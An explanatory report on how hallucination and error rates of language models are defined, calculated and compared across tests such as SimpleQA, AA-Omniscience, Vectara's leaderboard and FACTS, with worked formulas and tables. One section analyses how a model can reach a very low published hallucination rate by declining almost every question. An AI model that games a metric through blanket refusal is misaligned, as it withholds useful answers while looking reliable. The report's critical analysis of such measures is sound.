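# Hallucination and error rates in language models, and their effect on trust in AI in classrooms and among the public

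## What counts as a hallucination, and what an error rate measures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it is false and reads just like the rest. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, and their estimates of how common they are vary widely. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from evaluations of machine-written clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47%. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 90.5% of their questions wrongly. Both figures can be right because the tests were different. The clinical study counted sentences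 written by models that had a patient's data to work from, while GPT-4o-mini had to answer deliberately hard trivia questions from memory.

### How a model produces text

A model writes one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it until it predicts the next token well, and then train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers. When a user types a question, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, the software picks one of the likely ones, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A setting called the temperature controls how readily the software picks tokens other than the most likely one, so the same question can produce different answers. The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* points out that nothing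 in this process checks whether the text is true.

Models learn fluency from the same training, and more easily than they learn accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text provides examples of well-formed language but no labels marking statements as true or false. A model can learn spelling from its regular patterns, but no such pattern exists for a stranger's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, but the form of the answers doesn't show this.

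A model's output has some connection with the truth, because the training text contains a great many true statements and the likely continuation is therefore often true. The Scientific American article casts doubt on whether the outputs connect to any internal representation at all. That seems too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were accurate. But a reader sees only the prose, which can be equally smooth whether the answer is accurate or not.

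### What the word covers

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false, or that a document supplied to the model does not support. The second sense is older. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage that the original text did not support, even a true one. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Chatbots, however, often answer without a source document, and the term came to include false statements about the world.

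Liu and colleagues illustrate both senses with invented cases. In one, a model summarizes a news article and states that a company's revenue exceeded analysts' expectations, when the article reported that it missed them. Anyone can find the error by comparing the two texts. In the other, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. A checker has to consult a source outside the conversation to learn that Jon Fosse won.

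An answer can be a hallucination in one of these two senses but not the other. Suppose a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, asks where Holmes lives, and gets the reply that he is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues note that a summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general questions might not, because it is true. Similarly, in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters marked a model's inferences as hallucinations but did not report them as inaccurate. In one call, a doctor mentioned a patient's altered mental status and history of cirrhosis, and the model's summary added a condition nobody on the call had named, hepatic encephalopathy, which is a brain disorder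 that liver disease can cause.

Readers therefore need to know what kind of test produced a figure. A grounded test checks a model's output against a document that the model received. A closed-book test makes the model answer from memory, without documents or web search. The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" don't reliably distinguish the two, because researchers have changed what they mean. In the older usage, an extrinsic hallucination was a statement that nobody could verify from the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, uses the label for text inconsistent with the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues also apply it to text that contradicts external reality.

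An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. It makes no claim about the subject, so it cannot be a hallucination, though some tests score it no better than a wrong answer. Hedged answers are harder to classify. Wei and colleagues asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The right answer is Wout Weghorst, and their rules mark a response as incorrect if it adds that another player scored too, even with the words "I am not totally sure". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that openly uncertain answers should be distinguished from hallucinations, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible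 error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

### Errors of other kinds

Bang and colleagues do not call an outdated answer a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. Their example is a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which was wrong by the end of 2024 because Paris had held the Games. People who check chatbots' answers about the news have less reason to excuse outdated answers. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* lists factual errors from one such audit, including that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Pope Francis as the current pope in May 2025, the month after he died.

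Checking each written statement will not find omissions. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions separately from hallucinations and reported an omission rate of 3.45%. *Large language models in healthcare* instead classifies a "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination, because leaving out a safety warning may do as much harm as inventing a fact. That is a fair point about harm, but two hospitals that classify omissions differently could review identical notes and publish different hallucination rates.

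A reference to an article that does not exist is a hallucination. A missing reference, or a link to a real page that does not support the claim, is a sourcing fault, and either can accompany a true statement. *AI in conjunctivitis research* defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of references that are fake or inaccurate, so the rate does not measure the accuracy of the answers' medical content. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, instead combined many kinds of fault in one figure. Its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of responses, and major accuracy problems, which included outdated information as well as invented details, affected 20%.

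The word "hallucination" is disputed. In psychiatry it means a perception without an external stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing when it generates text. NIST, the US standards institute, prefers "confabulation" in its guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, writing from a department of psychiatry, worry in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* (2023) that the term could stigmatize people who do hallucinate, and suggest "AI misinformation" instead. The Scientific American article argues for "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth. The substitutes all have problems too. For example, "confabulation" is also a clinical metaphor, and Kim and colleagues now use it only for confident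 errors that persist however the tester rewords the question.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, and it answers 60 correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and declines to answer 20. Let *C* be the number of correct answers, *W* the number of wrong answers, *A* the number of abstentions and *N* the total number of questions, so that *N* = *C* + *W* + *A* = 100.

| Measure | In words | Formula | Result |
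|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers as a share of all questions | *C* / *N* | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Overall error rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | *W* / *N* | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Error rate when answering | Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | *W* / (*C* + *W*) | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | *W* / (*W* + *A*) | 20 / 40 = 50% |
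| Net score | Correct answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | 100 × (*C* − *W*) / *N* | 60 − 20 = 40 |

Each of the three error rates has been published as the rate of hallucination. OpenAI uses the phrase for the overall error rate, and Bang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the error rate when answering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the company Artificial Analysis, uses it for the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate. (It also includes partly correct answers in the denominator, but the example has none.) A reader who sees only the term "hallucination rate" cannot tell whether the model in the example should score 20%, 25% or 50%.

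The overall error rate is the chance that a person about to ask a question like those in the test will get a false answer. A person who already has an answer needs the error rate when answering, which excludes abstentions. The wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate covers only the 40 questions that the model did not get right, and is the share of them that it answered wrongly. This rate is the easiest of the three to misread, because "a hallucination rate of 50%" sounds as though half of the model's answers were false, when three quarters of them were correct.

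The wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate can also rise while errors become rarer. A stronger model might get 90 questions right and 8 wrong, and decline 2. Its overall error rate is 8%, and its error rate when answering is 8 out of 98, or about 8.2%. Its wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A headline saying that the stronger model hallucinates more would be based on a real statistic, but it would steer readers towards the weaker model, which gave more than twice as many false answers.

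Accuracy has a blind spot of its own. A model that gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and never declines, has the same accuracy as the model in the table and twice as many errors. The net score separates them, at 20 against 40, but only by fixing how bad a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues describe the general form, in which each wrong answer costs a penalty *p*:

score = 100 × (*C* − *pW*) / *N*

Jackson and colleagues set *p* at 1, which gives the model in the table a score of 40. With *p* = 9, its score would be 60 − 9 × 20 = −120. A positive score would then require more than nine correct answers for every wrong one, or over 90% of attempted questions right, and this model gets 75% right. A light penalty may be enough for a pub quiz, while questions about drug doses may need a heavy one. Under any penalty, a model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge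 that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

The example has one answer to each question, but a chatbot's reply may contain dozens of statements. A claim-level rate is the share of statements that are wrong, and a response-level rate is the share of replies with at least one error. If 2% of statements are wrong, each reply contains 20 statements and errors are independent, then 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about a third, of replies contain an error. Both rates would be accurate for the same system. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports both kinds of rate for its nursing notes.

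### What else fixes the meaning of a rate

Two tests can share a formula and a unit and still produce figures that nobody should compare. Five conditions matter most:

- The choice of questions. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, so their error rates describe hard questions and not a typical day's use.
- The model and its settings. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 more than once, at different settings, and the instructions count too: Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if confident.
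- Access to search. Jackson and colleagues allow no tools, whereas many chatbots can look things up, which brings errors of another sort: Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts how Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about bees powering computers as fact.
- The grader, meaning the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. The model that Bang and colleagues used judged correctness with 95.56% accuracy. The answer key can be at fault as well; Wei and colleagues put the error rate of their own test at around 3%, so a model that scored 3% wrong on it might have made no mistakes at all.
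- The date. Developers replace models, facts change and testers revise their questions. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, in October 2026, most models' net scores fell, although the models were the same as before.

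## Tests of what a model knows without looking anything up

Closed-book tests typically consist of short factual questions. The model must answer using only the information in its parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Two well-known examples are SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, and AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025 and revised in October 2026. Both use deliberately hard questions and record abstentions separately from wrong answers, but they combine these counts differently, and this can change which model scores higher.

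### SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Wei and colleagues had human trainers write the questions and told them to choose facts with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third trainer then answered a sample of 1,000 and matched the answer key 94.4% of the time. The researchers attributed about half of the mismatches to errors by the third trainer or the grader, and estimated from the other half that 3% of the test is faulty. The trainers could search the web, so 94.4% is not a human baseline for a test that models answer without looking anything up.

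The questions are hard because each was included only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4o, was wrong. This made the test good at separating models, since a quiz on which every model scores 95% is little help in ranking them. The rule may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models more than those of their competitors, because only OpenAI models' mistakes determined which questions qualified.

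A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Counting unattempted questions separately matters because one model can give more correct answers than another and also far more false ones. In 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined 35.0%. PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, also separates wrong answers from abstentions.

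Wei and colleagues summarized each model's results in an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. With *C* correct answers, *W* wrong answers and *N* questions, it simplifies to:

*F* = 2*C* / (*N* + *C* + *W*)

GPT-4o has a higher F-score on SimpleQA (38.4%) than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (35.0%). But if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, Claude does better, with a net score per 100 questions of about −7 (28.9 − 36.1) against about −23 for GPT-4o (38.2 − 60.8). The F-score does little to discourage guessing, which favours GPT-4o. One more guess raises the F-score, on average, whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F-score, which is only about 19% for GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and offered their penalty formula as an alternative. Other researchers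 have since rerun SimpleQA with penalties stated in the prompt.

In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. They had found wrong answers in the original answer key, many near-duplicate questions and too many questions on some topics. Near-duplicates matter because a single gap in a model's knowledge can count several times. Scores on the new version are not interchangeable with scores on the original, which has 4,326 questions.

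### How AA-Omniscience works

The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields in which people already use language models and need precise facts. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they contrast these with "trivia style" knowledge. Nobody is an expert in all 42 topics, so a person taking the whole test from memory would presumably leave most of it blank.

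An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote these questions from facts in official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many possible answers, into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer was about the documentation rather than Python. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. Fewer than 2% of the questions are about facts that first became public in 2025, so recent events explain few of the errors.

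Automation lets the company add topics cheaply, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might suit GPT-5 and related models better than others. They also note that all the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to users in countries such as Brazil.

The grader marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted. In the original test, the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with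 human graders more closely than the three other models the researchers tried.

Some of the grading rules are debatable. In the grader's instructions, one sample question is which version of NumPy, a programming library, introduced a certain feature. The correct answer is listed as 1.5.0, and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, though many programmers would accept it. Another sample question is who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. If a model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader must mark the reply "not attempted", even though Ginet is the right answer. Rules like these affect some models more than others, because some hedge or abbreviate more.

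Artificial Analysis publishes three scores from these grades: accuracy, the "hallucination rate" (how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining), and the net score, which it originally called the Omniscience Index.

The three scores had different leaders at launch in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Haiku led what Jackson and colleagues called "the hallucination leaderboard" in their announcement, but it gave more wrong answers than right ones. It answered 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions.

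### From the published rate to the share of wrong answers

The calculation for Haiku works for any model:

overall error rate = published rate × (1 − accuracy)

If the net score is available, the overall error rate is accuracy minus the net score, in percentage points.

On the version 1.1 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting with an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46. It was therefore wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions. Those wrong answers make up about 69% (22/32) of the questions it did not answer correctly. Anyone who took the 69% for the chance of a false answer would overstate that chance about threefold, even on questions this hard.

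The two measures can change by very different amounts, as they did in the same model's results on version 1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, against 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the formula gives overall error rates of 23.8% for the new model and 22.0% for the old one. Because the new model attempted more questions, it gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions, which left the net score unchanged.

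OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moved in the other direction. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put its rate at 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that accuracy had risen by 4 points. The announcement did not state the accuracy itself, but rearranging the formula gives a good estimate:

accuracy = (net score / 100 + published rate) / (1 + published rate)

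On the version 1 leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, Astra had net scores of 44 and 43 at two slightly lower effort settings. If its net score at maximum effort was also about 43, it answered (0.43 + 0.51) / 1.51, or about 62%, of all questions correctly and about 19% incorrectly. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 58% correctly and about 38% incorrectly. The announcement's claim that Astra hallucinates half as much as Sol therefore holds for the overall error rate as well as the published one.

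Google's Gemini 4 models do best on the published rate. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on version 1.1. Since the rate applies only to questions the model did not get right, Argon was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. It is not among the three models with the highest net scores, the third of which is 46. With a rate of 4%, this limits its accuracy to about 48%. Argon therefore gave a false answer to between 2% and 4% of the questions and left at least half without a fully correct answer.

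| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Published rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | at most about 48% | 4% | about 2% to 4% | at most 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | about 62% | 51% | about 19% | about 43 |
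| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | about 58% | 92% | about 38% | about 20 |

*Figures with "about" or "at most" follow from the published scores by the formulas above.*

Which model in the table is best depends on how much harm an error does. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader by net score, gives about nine fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, but also about 17 fewer incorrect ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good; otherwise Fable is. A student who will check every answer in a textbook might reasonably prefer Fable, but a pharmacist in a hurry should not.

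All of these results are much better than those of a year earlier. In November 2025, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it got about 49% of the original questions wrong. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 got 24% wrong and Astra about 19%, and the best net score had risen from 4.8 to 44.

Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis ranks the model first of 74 on its broader Intelligence Index, but that ranking depends little on how often the model is wrong. AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of the index, and within that share, accuracy counts twice as much as the hallucination rate. The rest of the index comes from tests of coding, science and office work.

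A developer's own tests can give very different figures for the same model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and later that day as 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Even before the revision, its figure for Astra was less than a tenth of the 51% from Artificial Analysis. The 51% is a share of only the questions that Astra did not get right on a test chosen for its difficulty, so the gap does not show that either organization was wrong. Astra is more reliable than Sol in both sets of figures.

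### Earning a low rate by declining to answer

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1, at 1%. The next lowest rate was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B has one billion parameters, which is very small for a language model, and it is very unlikely to have stored more facts than Fable 5.1 or Astra. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on their test rises clearly with size, because larger models store more facts.

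A small model can get such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Suppose a model answers 3 questions in 100 correctly, answers 1 incorrectly, and declines the other 96. Its published rate is 1 out of the 97 questions it did not answer correctly, or about 1%. Its net score is 2, and its error rate when answering is 1 out of 4, or 25%, slightly worse than Fable 5.1's.

When a model lacks the right answer, declining is safer than guessing, and the rate helps show which of the two a model tends to do. But it does not measure how often a model lacks the right answer, so a model that always declined would rank first on this rate alone, at 0%. At launch, no model came close to doing that. Even the one that declined most often, out of 36, attempted 42% of the questions. The result for MiniCPM5-1B suggests that the case may no longer be hypothetical.

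The net score is harder to exploit but has a related limitation. The hypothetical model that answers four questions and a model that gets 51% right and 49% wrong would both score 2, though most people would consider them very different assistants. Readers can tell the two apart if they have both accuracy and the net score, and can also calculate the overall error rate.

### Why most scores fell in version 1.1

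As models improved, more of them answered the easier questions correctly, so those questions no longer distinguished between models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed these "saturated" questions and the 600 it had published with the original test, added new questions, and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The company warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1.

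Removing easy questions from a test lowers a model's score even if its answers to the remaining questions don't change. The model in the earlier example gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. If 25 of the questions it answered correctly are removed, it gets 35 of 75 right, and its score falls from 60% to about 47%.

| Measure | Original 100 questions | Remaining 75 questions |
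|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 47% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 27% |
| Error rate when answering | 25% | 36% |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | 50% | 50% |
| Net score | 40 | 20 |

The net score halves and the overall error rate rises by a third, though the model has made no new errors. The wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate stays at 50% because it excludes questions the model gets right. This measure therefore has the advantage of being less sensitive than the others to how many easy questions a test contains, though it can still change when the hard questions do.

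The actual revision also added and corrected questions, so its effect varied by model. Most models' net scores fell, but Fable 5.1's rose from 43 to 46. Neither change is evidence that a model became better or worse. A chart joining version 1 and version 1.1 scores in a single line would show a false decline across much of the industry.

Once questions are public, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then repeat answers it would not otherwise have known. Removing the published questions also guarded against this. Artificial Analysis has published a new sample of questions and keeps the rest private. Across the 86 models it tested at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Models that had memorized the public questions would have done noticeably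 better on them, so there was no sign of memorization at launch. The comparison will be more informative after developers have had time to train on the new sample.

Small gaps on the leaderboard deserve little weight. Claude Opus 5.5 is only 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, and chance in the selection of the 3,000 questions could shift a net score like Fable 5.1's by about 3 points in either direction. A model's name can also be slightly misleading, because Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with a feature that passes requests flagged by Anthropic's safety systems to other Claude models. In the company's September tests, these other models produced about 4% of the text.

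### What the scores mean for a chatbot that searches the web

Many people now use chatbots that can look things up, and closed-book tests don't measure how often those chatbots are wrong. A question about an obscure court case may be nearly impossible to answer from memory but easy with a search engine. Search also introduces errors that a closed-book test can't detect. The 22% for Fable 5.1 could therefore be far too high for someone using search, and the right figure can't be calculated from the test.

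Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters, because a model must know enough to search for the right thing. They give the example of a question about "MCP", which in computing usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. A model that does not know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and return a well-sourced answer about something else. They also suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know relatively little but often decline questions they cannot answer, may suit systems with search tools, since they could pass those questions to the search engine. This is plausible, but AA-Omniscience gives models no tools, so it does not test whether they would search when they cannot answer.

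Few people also begin a conversation with a chatbot by telling it to answer only if confident, as the test does. A model that declines a fifth of the questions under that instruction might decline fewer without it, and some of the extra answers would be wrong. This could make the test's error rates too low as a guide to closed-book use, while the difficulty of the questions makes them too high. The published scores are not enough to work out which effect is larger.

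Testing memory and search separately is more useful. FACTS, a group of tests from Google DeepMind (2025), scores answers from memory separately from answers with web search. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the memory test and 55% lower on the search test. A user who saw only the memory result would have underestimated how much the newer model had improved at looking things up. Memory scores are most relevant when search is off or unavailable, or when a chatbot has search but doesn't use it. In the last case, the user may not notice unless the interface shows whether the model consulted any pages.

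## Tests against a supplied document and on everyday conversations

People often paste a report or a contract into a chatbot and ask for a summary. A closed-book score is a poor guide to how well the model will do this, because the model only has to stick to the facts in the document. Grounded tests measure whether it does. To test ordinary questions, a developer can collect prompts like those real users send, have the model answer them with web search on, and check the claims in each answer.

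### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has run one of the best-known grounded tests since November 2023. Originally, it asked each model to summarize about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, using only the facts in the text. A detector, a smaller model trained for this job, compared each summary with its source and scored it from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). Vectara counted a score below 0.5 as a hallucination and published the share of summaries below that threshold. This is a response-level rate, so a summary with one invented detail can count the same as one that is mostly invented.

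Because the detector checks a summary only against its source, a summary that repeats a mistake in the source passes, and one that adds a true detail may fail. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 14.3% in early 2025, against 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on. Vectara found that most of R1's hallucinations were "benign", meaning that general knowledge or logic supported them but the source did not. The 14.3% is therefore not the share of R1's summaries that contained falsehoods, but even benign additions would be a problem for a lawyer who needs a summary of what a witness said.

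A low hallucination rate doesn't mean the summaries are good, because a program that copied the first sentence of every article would score close to 0%.

By 2025 the test had become too easy for the best models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, and GPT-5's was 1.4%. In November 2025, Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. On the new documents, GPT-5's rate was above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had a rate of 3.3%. GPT-5's rate rose because the test was harder. The model had more text to keep track of, and probably wrote longer summaries with more room for errors.

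### FACTS, and why the rankings differ

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test, released in December 2024, has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. Judge models first reject any response that does not properly address the request, so a program can't score well by just copying out the document's first sentences. They then check whether the document supports everything in the response. The researchers originally averaged the verdicts of judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because a model tends to rate its own answers slightly higher than other models'.

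In December 2025, DeepMind published a second version with better judges, alongside its tests of memory, search and questions about images. These are some of the scores from that release, and higher is better:

| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower than its predecessor at keeping to a supplied document, although it scored higher on memory and search. A company that wanted a model to summarize its contracts could have made a mistake by choosing the newer one for its memory score.

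A model can do well on a grounded test even if it is poor at recalling facts, because the test supplies the knowledge. A small model that stores few facts can still report what is on the page, and may have less of its own to add. In an extreme case, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 had a hallucination rate of about 3.7% on Vectara's harder documents, much lower than GPT-5's, but scored only 3 out of 100 on SimpleQA in Microsoft's own tests. A larger model has more knowledge from training, and when it uses that knowledge to fill a gap in the document, the addition counts as an error even if it is true. This probably explains only part of the difference, since large models also misread documents.

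### Checking answers to everyday questions

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI then calculated the percentage of claims with an error of either kind and the percentage of responses with at least one major error.

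GPT-5 thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. For o3, the reasoning model it replaced, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The faster GPT-5 main also did better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but by a smaller margin. These models are more than a year old, but the figures are still useful because OpenAI's later reports give less detail about ordinary use.

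The same document reports that GPT-5 thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly without web access. As expected, this is much higher than the 4.5%, about nine times as high, because SimpleQA is deliberately hard and its error rate is a share of questions rather than of claims. Most everyday prompts are easier, and a typical answer to them includes several claims that are hard to get wrong.

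OpenAI also tested its models on two public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, such as biographies of notable people, with browsing on and off. GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in both settings, so browsing was not the whole reason for its improvement. The results without browsing matter to many people because software built on OpenAI's models often doesn't use the browsing tool that ChatGPT has by default.

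### From wrong claims to wrong answers

A claim-level rate of 1% sounds negligible, but a reader usually relies on a whole answer. Suppose that each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and that an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that a given claim is right is 1 − *p*. The probability that two claims are both right is (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and the probability that all *n* claims in an answer are right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In every other case the answer contains an error, so:

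probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of claims are wrong, an answer with ten claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>).

| Claims that are wrong | 5 claims in the answer | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

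By the same formula, a model can lower its response-level rate by making fewer claims per answer. If 1% of claims are wrong, cutting answers from 20 claims to 10 nearly halves the share of answers that contain an error, even though each claim is as reliable as before.

Real errors, however, cluster rather than occur independently, partly because some subjects are harder than others. A model may make no mistakes in an answer about photosynthesis and several in one about a minor medieval bishop. One error can also cause more. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may give the other person's birthplace, employer and books. It can also make several errors by taking claims from one inaccurate web page.

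When errors cluster, fewer answers contain an error, but those answers contain more of them. Suppose 100 answers make ten claims each, and 10 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. If each error is in a different answer, 10 answers contain an error. If all the errors are in one answer, every claim in that answer is wrong and the other 99 answers are correct. The share of answers with an error is therefore between 1% and 10%, and the formula's 9.6% is close to the top of that range.

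A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose that 90% of answers are about easy subjects, where 0.1% of claims are wrong, and 10% are about hard subjects, where 9.1% are wrong. The average is still 1% of claims. If each answer contains ten claims, about 1% of the easy answers and 61% of the hard ones contain an error, or about 7% of all answers. The average user gets fewer answers with errors than the formula implies, but someone who mostly asks about hard subjects gets far more than either the 1% or the 7% would lead them to expect.

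The same calculation works for OpenAI's figures, because a chart in its GPT-5 report also gives the average number of correct claims per response. GPT-5 thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response. If those were 95.5% of its claims, it made about 7.5 claims per response, of which about 0.34 were wrong.

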